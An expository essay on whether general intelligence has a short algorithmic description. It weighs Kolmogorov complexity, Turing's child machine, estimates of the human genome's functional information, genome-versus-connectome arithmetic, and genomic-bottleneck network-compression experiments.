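# Does General Intelligence Have a Short Description? The Arguments from the Genome, Evolution, the Cortex and AIXI

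## What it means for intelligence to have a short description

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can, from holding a conversation to proving a theorem. Researchers call a machine with that ability an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that the ability comes from a compact algorithm, a step-by-step procedure short enough for someone to find and write down. They point to the human genome, which is small for something that builds a brain, and to how slowly natural selection can add to it. They also point to the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which looks much the same all over, and to a theory called AIXI, which defines an ideal agent in one line of mathematics. Their opponents think intelligence consists of many separate mechanisms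 and a great deal of knowledge, with no compact core.

The physicist Michael Nielsen warns against relying on intuition to decide whether intelligence has a simple algorithm in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. A sixteenth-century astronomer could have thought the steady motion of the stars and the unpredictable appearance of comets too varied for a simple explanation, yet a century later Newton's law of gravitation accounted for both, as well as the tides. Human thought may likewise seem too varied for a short algorithm. Nielsen grants that it is equally possible, logically, that brains evolved many distinct mechanisms under many different pressures. The astronomy example therefore proves little about brains, but it does show that complicated behavior is poor evidence of a complicated underlying mechanism.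 Judging whether intelligence has a short description requires a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on appearances.

### Measuring the length of a description

The length of a description is usually measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so twenty bits can single out one item among 2²⁰, or about a million. A thing's description length is the number of bits needed to specify it exactly, given a decoder that turns the description into the thing. For a computer program, the decoder is the computer that runs it.

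In the 1960s the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov and others made this precise. Take a universal computer U, meaning one that can imitate any other computer if it gets the right instructions. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program p that makes U output x:

K_U(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

For example, a plain list of the first million decimal digits of pi takes about 3.3 million bits, at about 3.3 bits per digit. But a program of a few hundred characters can calculate them all, so their Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few thousand bits.

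A record of a million fair coin tosses takes a million bits, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter. There are 2^1,000,000 possible records but fewer than 2^999,980 programs that are more than 20 bits shorter than the record, and each program prints at most one record. So fewer than one record in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits. The digits of pi look just as patternless as the tosses, even though a short program can print them.

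No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so it is easier to prove that intelligence has a short description than to prove that it doesn't. Exhibiting a short intelligent program would prove that it does, but decades of failed searching would prove almost nothing, because the shortest program may simply be hard to find.

The measure also depends on the choice of computer, or equally of programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

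K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that lets U run anything written for V. Putting the interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for x that runs on U. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x, so the choice of language hardly matters for very long objects.

The choice of machine can greatly change the description length of a single short object. An engineer could design a computer on which a one-bit command starts a complete AGI, and on that machine general intelligence would have a one-bit description. The invariance theorem would still hold, because the constant it allows between machines would be large enough to cover the whole AGI program. The claim that intelligence is simple therefore has content only if the decoder wasn't built with the intelligence already in it. The same problem arises in everyday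 programming, where a thousand lines of Python depend on an interpreter and libraries that are far longer. It seems fair to leave a matrix multiplication routine out of the count but not a library that contains a trained language model, and the cases in between require judgment.

Kolmogorov complexity applies to one exact object, but general intelligence is a standard that many different programs might meet, so the quantity in dispute is the length of the shortest program that meets it. The human brain meets it, so an upper bound on the bits needed to specify a brain before it has learned anything is also an upper bound on the length of the shortest program, provided the decoder is fair. The argument from the genome uses such a bound. But a messy brain does not rule out a tidy program that works in some other way. Nielsen treats his question as equivalent to asking for a simple algorithm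 that thinks along essentially the same lines as a human brain, though he allows that other forms of intelligence may exist. There are more ways for a short program to meet a standard that includes those other forms.

### Program, mind, data and computation

"The description of an intelligence" can mean several things, and their sizes differ wildly.

"Intelligence" can mean the learning program, the instructions a system has before any experience, which improve its performance as data comes in. It can also mean the finished mind, with every word, face and fact it has learned. Nielsen roughly estimates that a finished human brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons and that, if ten numbers characterize each connection, storing the full record would take about 70 quadrillion bits. The shortest description of the same brain could be much smaller, since the record may contain many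 regularities, but the estimate still suggests that an adult mind would be very hard to write by hand.

The data is everything the learner saw, heard and read while learning. The computation is the number of steps the machine performs. Description length does not include computation, so one of two equally short programs may finish in a second while the other runs for billions of years.

A simple inequality ties three of these together. Suppose the learning program is deterministic, so that the same data always produces the same mind. Then the program and the data between them specify the mind completely, and

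K(mind) ≤ K(program) + K(data) + a small term for joining the two

A mind can therefore hold a vast amount of information even though its learning program is tiny, because the rest came in through the senses. The claim that intelligence is simple and the claim that it takes a great deal of knowledge may both be true, if the first is about the program and the second is about the mind.

The claim that general intelligence has a short description is about the learning program. It has to restrict the data the program receives, much as it had to restrict the choice of decoder. A bare universal computer takes very few bits to describe, and it becomes an AGI if a programmer feeds it the complete code of one as "data", but nobody would call it a good learner. The data must be the sort of thing the world supplies anyway, such as sights, sounds, text and the results of the learner's own actions, and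 nobody may hide the design in it. Even then, the division between program and data isn't fixed. A programmer can write in a fact about physics or leave the system to discover it, and each fact written in lengthens the program but leaves the system less to learn.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of programming only a learner and letting it acquire the rest from experience goes back at least to Alan Turing (1950), the British mathematician who had defined the universal computer in 1936. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Near the end, he considered how to program a machine to play the game well.

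Turing first estimated how long it would take to write the program by hand. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He leaned towards the low end, supposed that most of it was used for visual impressions, and said he would be surprised if playing the imitation game satisfactorily took more than 10⁹ bits, at least against a blind opponent. That was half his figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand binary digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years would produce 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 digits, or roughly 10⁹, if they threw nothing away. He concluded that a faster method seemed desirable.

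Turing instead divided an adult mind into its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience, and proposed programming only the initial state. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook: "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." Blank sheets add capacity but almost no description length, since specifying a thousand of them takes little more than describing one sheet and giving the number 1,000. Nearly all of the description is therefore of the mechanism. Turing hoped there was so little mechanism that something similar would be easy to program, and he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

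Turing did not estimate the size of the mechanism, and he acknowledged that he had little evidence. He also left undecided how much to build in. The child machine could be as simple as possible, or it could start with a complete system of logical inference, in which case definitions and propositions would fill most of its memory. The second machine would have a much longer description.

Turing also drew a parallel between evolution and the development of a child machine. The machine's structure corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to work faster than evolution, because a person who can trace the cause of a weakness doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation. This parallel resembles the later arguments from the genome and from the speed of evolution.

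Turing also observed that if a teacher can only reward and punish, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, at one bit apiece. A pupil would need a billion of them to take in 10⁹ bits. So the machine needs richer channels, such as a language in which the teacher can give it orders. Turing had built one small child machine and taught it a few things, by a method he thought too unorthodox for the result to count as a real success. He added that the teacher of such a machine would often have little idea of what was going on inside it, so a short learning program can still produce a mind that is hard to understand.

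### How short is short

People who call the program short disagree widely about its length. AIXI is at the bottom of the range. It fits on a single line, but that line relies on mathematical notation as its decoder, and no computer can run it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate of about a million lines of code for the design of the brain is near the top.

The programmers' guesses fall in between. John Carmack, who programmed much of the video games *Doom* and *Quake* and later turned to AI, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI would likely take "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions", though he said nobody can be certain. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library and the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, discussed whether AGI could fit in 10,000 lines in *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), an episode of the Lightcone podcast from the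 startup investor Y Combinator. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatic summary of the interview, he thinks it might, with the code operating on a large knowledge base. The 10,000 lines would not include that knowledge base, so the finished mind could be much larger than the program.

Nielsen admits to a prejudice in favor of a simple algorithm, but in Neural Networks and Deep Learning he writes that he does not believe anyone will ever find a really short program for AI, by which he means one of up to a thousand lines. He does not expect an easily described neural network to achieve AI either. He still recommends acting as though such a program existed, because optimists try more things and so discover more, and what they learn may let them write a longer program that works. He quotes the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who said during a debate about AI in the 1980s that some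 of the developments under discussion might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, a thousand lines of code come to about 320,000 bits and a million lines to about 320 million, before any compression. Turing's figure of 10⁹ bits for a hand-written program that plays the imitation game is about three million lines. Someone who believes in a "simple" algorithm may therefore mean one as long as a long magazine article or one as long as a shelf of encyclopedias, and evidence that the longer length is enough does not show that the shorter one is. Schwartz's remark is also compatible with most of this range. If each of a hundred great ideas took 300 lines to write down, the program would total 30,000 lines, which is within Carmack's estimate, but it could still be very far from finished because the ideas have to be found first.

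Writers on AI risk cared about the length because a few people, or even one, might find a short program, possibly without warning, although short code need not be easy to find. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user named toby asked whether there might already be enough computing power and training data for a superhuman AGI, and "we are just waiting on that one clever idea".

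## How many bits the human genome holds

The human genome offers an upper bound on the length of a learning program, because it is a description of a general learner that already works. The genome argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human genome carries the innate design of the brain.
2. The genome holds few bits.
3. Given a normal upbringing, that innate design is enough for general learning.
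4. Therefore a description of a general learner exists that is no longer than the genome.

The third premise is the least controversial. Nearly every child who grows up among people learns to talk, reason and do whatever work their surroundings require. Their upbringing counts as data rather than part of the program.

Good evidence also supports the first premise. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behavior comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and complexity, and a pup raised by a mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents. Fostering rules out teaching as the explanation, but the egg and the womb could still play a part. They belong to the decoder, so any design they contribute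 must be counted in addition to the genome's bits.

The second premise concerns the size of the human genome, which ranges from under 20 megabytes to nearly 800, depending on which DNA one counts.

### Counting the bases

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases. Picking one of four takes two bits, so the roughly 3 billion bases of the human genome take 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Pratas and Pinho report in *JARVIS2* that the first complete human sequence has 3,117,292,120 bases. At two bits each, they take 779 megabytes.

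Each person has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the second adds little information. *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks* (Silva, Pratas and Pinho, 2020) reports that a program with one human genome as a reference can store another in about 4 megabytes.

The raw length of a genome is a poor guide to how much design it holds. Zador points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as the human one. Silva and colleagues compressed several whole genomes with the same program, and the genome of the Norway spruce, which has no brain, took 1.71 gigabytes, while the human genome took 561 megabytes. So 750 megabytes is a valid upper bound but probably a very loose one.

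### How much of the DNA matters

Functional DNA is the part of the genome whose sequence affects fitness, so selection preserves it. Biologists usually estimate how much there is by comparing species. Where mutations are harmful, their carriers leave fewer descendants, so the sequence changes little over millions of years while the DNA around it accumulates mutations. Biologists call this purifying selection, and they call the preserved DNA constrained.

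Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, used insertions and deletions, the mutations that add or remove bases, to estimate how much of the genome is under selection. In DNA that does nothing, these mutations fall more or less at random, and a statistical model predicts the lengths of the stretches between them. The team aligned the human genome with those of other mammals, found more long undisturbed stretches than the model predicted, and attributed the excess to selection. Humans and mice share only about 69 million bases of constrained DNA, or 2.2% of the human genome. Species whose DNA has diverged less from the human sequence share more, because functional DNA outside the protein-coding genes is gained and lost as species evolve. The team extrapolated this trend to the present day and estimated that 253 million bases, or 8.2% of the human genome,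 are constrained, with a 95% range of 220 to 286 million. At two bits a base, that is 63 megabytes, with a range of 55 to 72.

Rands and colleagues warn that the extrapolation may have inflated the estimate and that their range doesn't reflect this uncertainty. Their method also counts a base as functional if deleting it would do harm, even if any of the four bases would work equally well there. In that respect, 63 megabytes overstates the information that selection preserves.

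The Zoonomia project aligned the genomes of 240 species of placental mammals, which let it score individual bases for constraint. One of its papers, *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, counts 100,651,377 bases as strongly constrained, which is 3.53% of the bases scored, or 25 megabytes. The project's early estimate for DNA under any degree of constraint was about 13%, or 93 megabytes. The final version of its main paper, published in 2023, gave at least 10.7%, or 83 megabytes.

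Mutation rates also put an upper limit on the functional share of the genome. According to *The Case for Junk DNA*, each person is born with 70 to 150 new mutations, and estimates suggest that humans can sustain 2 to 10 harmful ones per generation. If mutations land at random and most of those in functional DNA do harm, at most about 10% of the genome, or 75 megabytes, can be functional. The biologist Dan Graur made a similar calculation in 2017, based on how many children people would need to have to make up for losses from harmful mutations. He thought the functional share was unlikely to exceed 15% and put the outer limit at 25%, or 188 megabytes.

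These ceilings depend heavily on how much harm a typical mutation does. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, calculated how widely fitness would vary in a large population where selection removes harmful mutations as fast as new ones arise. The variance of the logarithm of fitness is n × u × s, where n is the number of functional sites, u is the rate of harmful mutation per site and s is the fraction by which one such mutation reduces fitness. If n × u is 100 and each mutation reduces fitness by 1%, the variance is 1, and people one standard deviation above the average would have 2.7 times the typical fitness. If each mutation reduces fitness by only 0.01%, the variance is 0.01. A population could therefore tolerate a large functional share of the genome if nearly all harmful mutations were very mild.

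The highest estimate, 600 megabytes, comes from ENCODE, a consortium that mapped biochemical activity along the genome and in 2012 assigned a function to 80% of it. Rands and colleagues object that ENCODE's result depends on the choice of experiments and statistical cutoffs. They also doubt that a stretch of DNA has a function merely because cells copy it into RNA. Their own estimate is about a tenth of ENCODE's, which implies that much of the biochemically active DNA could be deleted without affecting fitness. The genome argument should use the evolutionary definition, which counts DNA as functional only if changing it affects fitness, because a description of the brain can leave out any base whose identity makes no difference.

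Even functional DNA can take very few bits to describe. In *The evolution of imperfection and imperfection of evolution*, Graur (2016) distinguishes "literal" DNA, where selection acts on the order of the bases, from "indifferent" DNA, where only presence or absence matters. Recording the exact sequence of a 500-base indifferent spacer would take 1,000 bits, but specifying "any 500 bases" takes only a few.

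| Which DNA counts | Share of the genome | Megabytes at 2 bits a base |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (complete sequence) | 100% | 779 |
| ENCODE, biochemically active | 80% | 600 |
| Graur's outer limit, 2017 | 25% | 188 |
| Zoonomia, any constraint (final version) | at least 10.7% | 83 |
| *The Case for Junk DNA*, ceiling | 10% | 75 |
| Rands and colleagues, present-day constraint | 8.2% | 63 |
| Zoonomia, strong constraint | 3.53% | 25 |
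| Rands and colleagues, shared with mice | 2.2% | 17 |

The last two rows are too low to be safe upper bounds, because they leave out DNA that is under weaker selection or became functional more recently. The evolutionary estimates are roughly tens of megabytes, with a cautious upper limit of somewhat over 100 megabytes.

### What compression achieves

All these figures use two bits per base. A compressor can use fewer if the sequence contains patterns. Kurzweil's version of the genome argument relies on lossless compression, which lets a program restore every base exactly, to about 50 megabytes.

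Real compressors come nowhere near 50 megabytes. Pratas and Pinho tested many of them on the complete human sequence. Gzip needed more than 779 megabytes, which is worse than writing each base in two bits. Two other general-purpose programs, bzip2 and lzma, got no lower than 1.658 bits per base, or about 646 megabytes. JARVIS2, which Pratas and Pinho designed for DNA, reached 1.395 bits per base, or 544 megabytes. Sousa, Pinho and Pratas (2024) report in *JARVIS3* that its successor set a record for the benchmark at about 539 megabytes, or 1.38 bits per base. Language models trained on DNA haven't beaten this. The best one in *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models* reaches 1.47 bits per base and comes fourth on the same benchmark.

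The record for compressing the human genome is nearly eleven times 50 megabytes. Nobody can rule out a much shorter program that prints the genome, but a further tenfold reduction looks very unlikely. Researchers have worked on compressing DNA since 1993, and JARVIS3 improved on JARVIS2 by only 1.2% on average across its test data.

The genome is hard to compress because so much of it arose by chance. About half of it consists of copies of mobile DNA sequences that have inserted themselves in many places. A compressor can use the similarity between copies to save space, but each copy has since accumulated its own random mutations, and a lossless compressor has to record every one.

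The 4-megabyte figure that Silva and colleagues mention for a whole human genome leaves out the reference genome, which the decoder already has and which contains nearly all of the information, so it is not a counterexample.

A figure near 50 megabytes therefore requires leaving out the DNA that does nothing. The genome argument allows this, since that DNA isn't needed to build a brain, but the result is no longer a lossless copy of the genome. If the 253 million bases that Rands and colleagues consider functional compressed as well as the whole genome, they would take about 44 megabytes. They may compress less well, because Rands and colleagues count very little of the mobile DNA as functional, and its many similar copies make the whole genome easier to compress.

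### The brain's share

The genome also has to build the liver, the skin and the rest of the body, so the brain's design should take fewer bits than the genome's functional total. Nobody has measured how many fewer. In the Allen Institute's atlas of the adult human brain, published in 2012, 84% of genes were active somewhere in the brain, but many of those genes do jobs that every cell needs.

It is unclear how to divide the bits between the brain and the rest of the body. A living brain needs genes that help cells burn sugar, but a program running on a computer would not. A gene that guides growing nerve fibers may also guide blood vessels. Some brain functions, such as controlling breathing, have little to do with general intelligence. Any figure for the brain's share is therefore a guess. The safe course is to assign all functional DNA to the brain, which keeps the bound valid but makes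 it looser.

### The genome and the connectome

The genome looks small mainly in comparison with the brain's wiring, and Zador estimates the gap. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with more than 10³ connections, or synapses, for a total of about 10¹⁴. Specifying where a connection leads means picking one of 10¹¹ neurons, which takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. Listing every connection therefore takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 460,000 gigabytes, without recording connection strengths. Zador calls the gap "at least six orders of magnitude", though dividing by the genome's 6 billion bits gives a factor of about 600,000. If only the 63 megabytes of functional DNA count, the factor is about 7 million.

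People have drawn different conclusions from this gap. In *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), the astronomer Carl Sagan compared roughly 10¹⁰ bits in human genes with 10¹³ in the brain, and took the difference as a sign of how far learned information had outgrown inherited information. In *Human Natures* (2000), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote of a "gene shortage". He divided at least 100 trillion synapses among the 100,000 genes that biologists then thought humans had, which gave a billion synapses per gene, and concluded that genes could not control human behavior in any detail. Later counts reduced the number of protein-coding genes to about 20,000, which raises the figure to about five billion.

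*Lost in translation* presents a modern version of this argument. Even if each synapse needs only one bit and the entire genome is devoted to the brain, the genome is more than 10,000 times too small to specify every synapse. The paper infers that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. Zador nevertheless thinks that much behavior is innate, and that the genome must contain rules for wiring the brain instead of a list of connections.

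The arithmetic supports Zador's conclusion about rules, since a genome cannot hold a list longer than itself. It doesn't support Ehrlich's, because the number of synapses per gene doesn't measure how much the genes determine. In Zador's example of a nervous system laid out as a grid, the single rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors" would determine every connection, however many neurons there were, so the wiring would be entirely innate.

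A list of connections can also greatly overstate the information in a real brain. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* sorts 131,811 fruit fly neurons into cell types and produces a wiring diagram with 8,453 nodes. It also mentions a successful model of large parts of the fly's visual system. The model has only 734 free parameters because cells of the same type share their settings.

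Experiments with artificial networks show that compact rules can produce wiring that works. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, trained a small network, representing the genome, to generate the connection strengths of a larger one. They compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude, and the larger networks could perform close to their fully trained level before any training of their own. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the idea to networks with feedback connections and gets equally good performance from far more compressed solutions on two small tasks, including telling whether a count is odd or even. These tasks are much narrower than general learning, so the experiments make it plausible that a short description can wire a brain, but we can't use them to estimate how short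 it could be.

### The worm C. elegans

Unlike the human genome, the genome of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is large enough to list every connection between the animal's neurons. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and the wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. Picking one neuron out of 302 takes a little over 8 bits, so by Zador's method a full list of the connections takes about 58,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes. The genome has about 100 million bases, which is 200 million bits or 25 megabytes, roughly 3,500 times the size of the list.

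The worm's genome has room to list every connection in its nervous system, but the human genome is too short to do the same for the brain. It is about 30 times as long as the worm's, while the human brain has roughly 300 million times as many neurons, and the list of connections grows with the number of neurons. The human genome therefore has to encode rules for forming connections.

Zador cites the worm as a case where the genome can encode a lookup table, an explicit list of connections. The genome has room for such a list, but the worm does not appear to use one. *Using Expression Profiles of Caenorhabditis elegans Neurons To Identify Genes* shows that combinations of a few active genes predict with good accuracy which neighboring neurons connect. The paper acknowledges that its method was biased towards finding simple combinations because it searched for them. But it also cites an older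 observation that a neuron forms a different set of synapses when it ends up among different neighbors from usual, which would not be expected if the worm used a fixed list.

The worm *C. elegans* also shows how loose a genome bound can be. Its genome gives a bound of 25 megabytes, but the wiring of its nervous system fits in 7 kilobytes. The wiring isn't the whole design, because the genome also has to specify how each kind of neuron behaves and how to build the rest of the worm. Even so, the length of the genome gives almost no idea of how simple the wiring is. The human bound may or may not be equally loose.

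### What a bound of tens of megabytes allows

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues from the genome's 750 megabytes that the brain's design cannot be very large, and he derives a tighter bound of 25 megabytes from the speed of natural selection. Some critics object that the genome is not a complete description, because cells and the environment contribute to the result. Others doubt that the power of intelligence comes from the innate design. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about AI in 2008, expects most of that power to come from a large stock of accumulated content rather than a few insights about architecture. If Hanson is right, the bound could be correct and still be of little use for estimating how hard AGI is to build.

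If the cell is a fair decoder, the bound rules out the claim that the brain starts life with billions of bits of innate knowledge or with a separately specified circuit for every skill. The 63 megabytes of functional DNA come to about 500 million bits, half of what Turing thought a program might need to play the imitation game. At 320 bits a line, that is about 1.6 million lines of code.

That figure is above Kurzweil's estimate and far above Carmack's. The genome is compatible with both estimates, but it gives no reason to prefer the smaller one.

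The bound is also consistent with the view that intelligence has no compact core. Five hundred million bits could specify 10,000 separate mechanisms, with about 160 lines of code for each. The genome for such a brain would be as long as the genome for a brain with one elegant learning algorithm and much supporting machinery.

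## What cells, growth and experience add to the genome

The length of the genome is an upper bound on the length of a learning program only if the genome carries the whole design of the brain. To build a brain, DNA also needs an egg cell, the laws of chemistry and physics, a womb, and then light, sound and other people. Any of these might hold some of the design, and a count of DNA bases would miss it. The biologist PZ Myers raised this objection to Kurzweil's argument in 2010.

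Biologists also disagree about whether genes carry "information" about the body. In *The Concept of Information in Biology*, John Maynard Smith (2000) quotes critics who say that a chemical process is not a signal and that cells contain no coder or transmitter. He replies that molecules can carry a message as well as sound waves can, and that natural selection was the coder. A harder problem comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, under which one thing carries information about another whenever the two are correlated. By that definition, a child's diet carries information about the child's growth just as a gene for short limbs does. Maynard Smith therefore reserves the word for things that have their form because of its effects. This includes genes, whose sequences were selected for what they do, but excludes a black cloud, which predicts rain but isn't black for that reason.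 *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* disagrees and calls genomic "encoding" a metaphor that works only if the surroundings are normal.

The length of a learning program doesn't depend on who is right about the word. Bits from a mother's diet or the random jostling of molecules count towards the Kolmogorov complexity of a brain just as bits from DNA do. But an engineer needs to reproduce those particular bits only if the ability to learn depends on them. If any ordinary diet and jostling would also have produced a child who can learn, the engineer can substitute something generic, which adds almost nothing to the program's length.

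### What growth can add by itself

A newborn's brain looks far more complicated than a fertilized egg, so growth might seem to create information. A deterministic process can create very little. Suppose a program p runs for t steps from a starting state s and reaches the state x. Then p, s and the number t together specify x, and

K(x) ≤ K(p) + K(s) + log₂ t + a small term for joining the parts

Nine months contain about 2 × 10²² femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Even if development took one step every femtosecond, writing down the number of steps would take only about 75 bits.

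*Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Persistent Patterns and Colliding Particles* (Zenil, Kiani and Tegnér, 2018) illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules produce patterns that travel and collide, and that can be arranged to form a universal computer. Yet the complexity of the whole grid can grow no faster than the logarithm of the running time. An observer who sees only a small window of the grid may think it grows faster, because patterns enter from outside and the events in the window look random.

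Chaotic systems can also appear to create information that was already in their starting state. *Algorithmic Chaos* analyzes one that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and discards the whole-number part. In binary, each doubling moves the digits one place to the left, which exposes the next digit of the starting number. If the starting number is random, the results are as unpredictable as coin tosses. An embryo that amplifies tiny molecular differences likewise gets its extra bits from the molecules, so those bits count as chance and not as a product of growth.

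*Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem”* applies the same limit to the brain. It infers that the brain's true complexity is many orders of magnitude below the zettabytes (10²¹ bytes) of data that some neuroscientists think they need to understand it. This holds for the part of the brain that the genome determines, but chance and experience can add much more complexity.

### How a short code grows a large network

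The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger studies how genes wire the fruit fly's brain. In the podcast interview *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (Brain Inspired, 2022), he says that very little information is enough to grow a network, but that nobody can predict the finished network from that information without growing it. The host describes his view as the idea that information increases with time and energy. Kolmogorov complexity does not increase in this way, but growth does increase the amount of structure that exists in full, and producing that structure takes computation. Hiesinger also says that growing networks from an artificial genome and selecting those that work takes enormously more time and energy than training a random network.

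Repetition accounts for much of the growth. A cell that doubles 37 times produces about 137 billion cells, more than the 100 billion neurons in a human brain, and the number 37 can be written in six bits. The cells also have to become different from one another. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that this happens through the family tree of dividing cells. Related cells have similar gene activity, so the growing tissue contains gradients of it that nerve fibers can follow.

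Maynard Smith describes an experiment that shows how little a gene may need to specify. Researchers put a mouse gene involved in eye development into fruit flies and activated it in a developing leg. A fly's compound eye grew on the leg. The mouse gene switched on eye development, and the fly's own genes determined the kind of eye. This supports the decoder objection, since the same gene has different results in different animals. But the part of the decoder that made the difference consists of other genes, which a count of the whole genome already includes.

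Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, compare the genome to part of a variational autoencoder, a neural network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses each training image, such as a picture of a horse, into a short list of numbers. The decoder expands such a list into an image, with some randomness, so every new horse is a little different. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the DNA holds the short list, and the cells of the embryo are the decoder. Mitchell and Cheney prefer this analogy to a blueprint because parts of the genome don't correspond to parts of the body.

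The analogy also shows how the genome argument could fail. An autoencoder's decoder contains many trained connection strengths, usually far more than there are numbers in the short list it expands, so the length of the list would greatly understate the length of the whole description. But an embryo gets only its first decoder, the egg, from outside. As Mitchell and Cheney point out, it builds the others itself as it grows. Each new type of cell makes its own set of proteins from the genome, and these proteins then activate different stretches of DNA.

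### The genomic bottleneck experiments

In experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues in Zador's group, a small network called the g-network represents the genome and generates a larger one, the p-network (for phenotype). Every neuron in the p-network has a binary label. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the whole p-network. The g-network is too small to memorize each connection, so it has to learn regularities.

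In each round, Shuvaev and colleagues trained the p-network briefly on its task, then trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. The next round started from the g-network's imperfect copy. They ran 500 rounds for the image tasks. Finally, they tested a freshly generated p-network with no further training. The tasks included recognizing handwritten digits (MNIST), recognizing ten kinds of object in color photographs (CIFAR-10), playing the video game BeamRider, and making a simulated animal run (HalfCheetah).

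| Task | Parameters in the p-network | Compression | Performance before training | Performance of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| BeamRider | 3.3 million | 3,570-fold | nearly perfect | reference level |
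| HalfCheetah | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | close to the final level | reference level |

The g-network that reached 94% accuracy on MNIST had 1,973 parameters, or about 8 kilobytes at 32 bits each. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated connection strengths, accuracy fell to chance, which is 10% on either image task. The g-network had therefore encoded the arrangement of the strengths as well as their typical sizes.

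Transfer to new tasks gave mixed results. A p-network whose connections were generated by a g-network trained on digits learned to recognize clothing somewhat more slowly than one that started from random connections. Transfer from the CIFAR-10 photographs to pictures of house numbers worked much better. Copying the trained connections cut the training time from about 20 passes through the data to one, and generating them with a g-network worked equally well with 92 times fewer parameters. When the team transferred only the first layer, the generated version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes and the direct copy after 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random connections, presumably because those layers were specialized for the old task.

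Without compression, the networks controlling the simulated cheetah often learned odd tricks, such as flipping over and gliding on its back. The networks produced by the g-network ran conventionally and adapted faster when Shuvaev and colleagues increased gravity by 50%.

The compressed description can stay short as the network grows. A unique label for each of N neurons needs only about log₂ N bits per label, so the smallest possible g-network grows only as the logarithm of N. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* reports a similar advantage for networks made of repeated copies of one module. When the task requires a longer memory, the network needs more modules and the number of directly trained connections increases in proportion, but the generator that produces those connections stays nearly the same size.

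The human genome would still need to compress far more than these experiments did. Alexei Koulakov, a co-author of the study, says in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* that the cortex requires 400,000-fold compression, which technology cannot yet match. That figure applies if the genome determines every connection. The genome has less to compress if chance or experience determines many of them.

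The experiments also compressed skill, not the ability to learn. On CIFAR-10, the generated networks initially performed better than random ones but then improved at the same rate. The programmers supplied the learning rule and the layout of the layers, which the compression figures exclude. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest optimizing the learning rules together with the wiring as a future extension, which would come closer to testing whether a general learner has a short description.

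### What physics and the egg supply

Maynard Smith accepts that a gene needs a cell to translate it, but notes that a computer program also needs a computer. Genes do not have to encode the laws of physics and chemistry. For example, a chain of amino acids usually folds into a working protein by itself under suitable conditions. Mitchell and Cheney give membrane tension and the forces that make cells stick together as further examples, but leave open how much such self-organization contributes.

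Physics probably adds few bits to the description, since the known equations and constants fit on a few pages. The same laws govern spruce seeds and human eggs, so they can't explain why only the eggs produce brains. But no computer could simulate every molecule in an embryo, so an engineer would have to replace the chemistry with simpler rules. Nobody knows how long those rules would be, and by the invariance theorem their length has to be added to the genome's.

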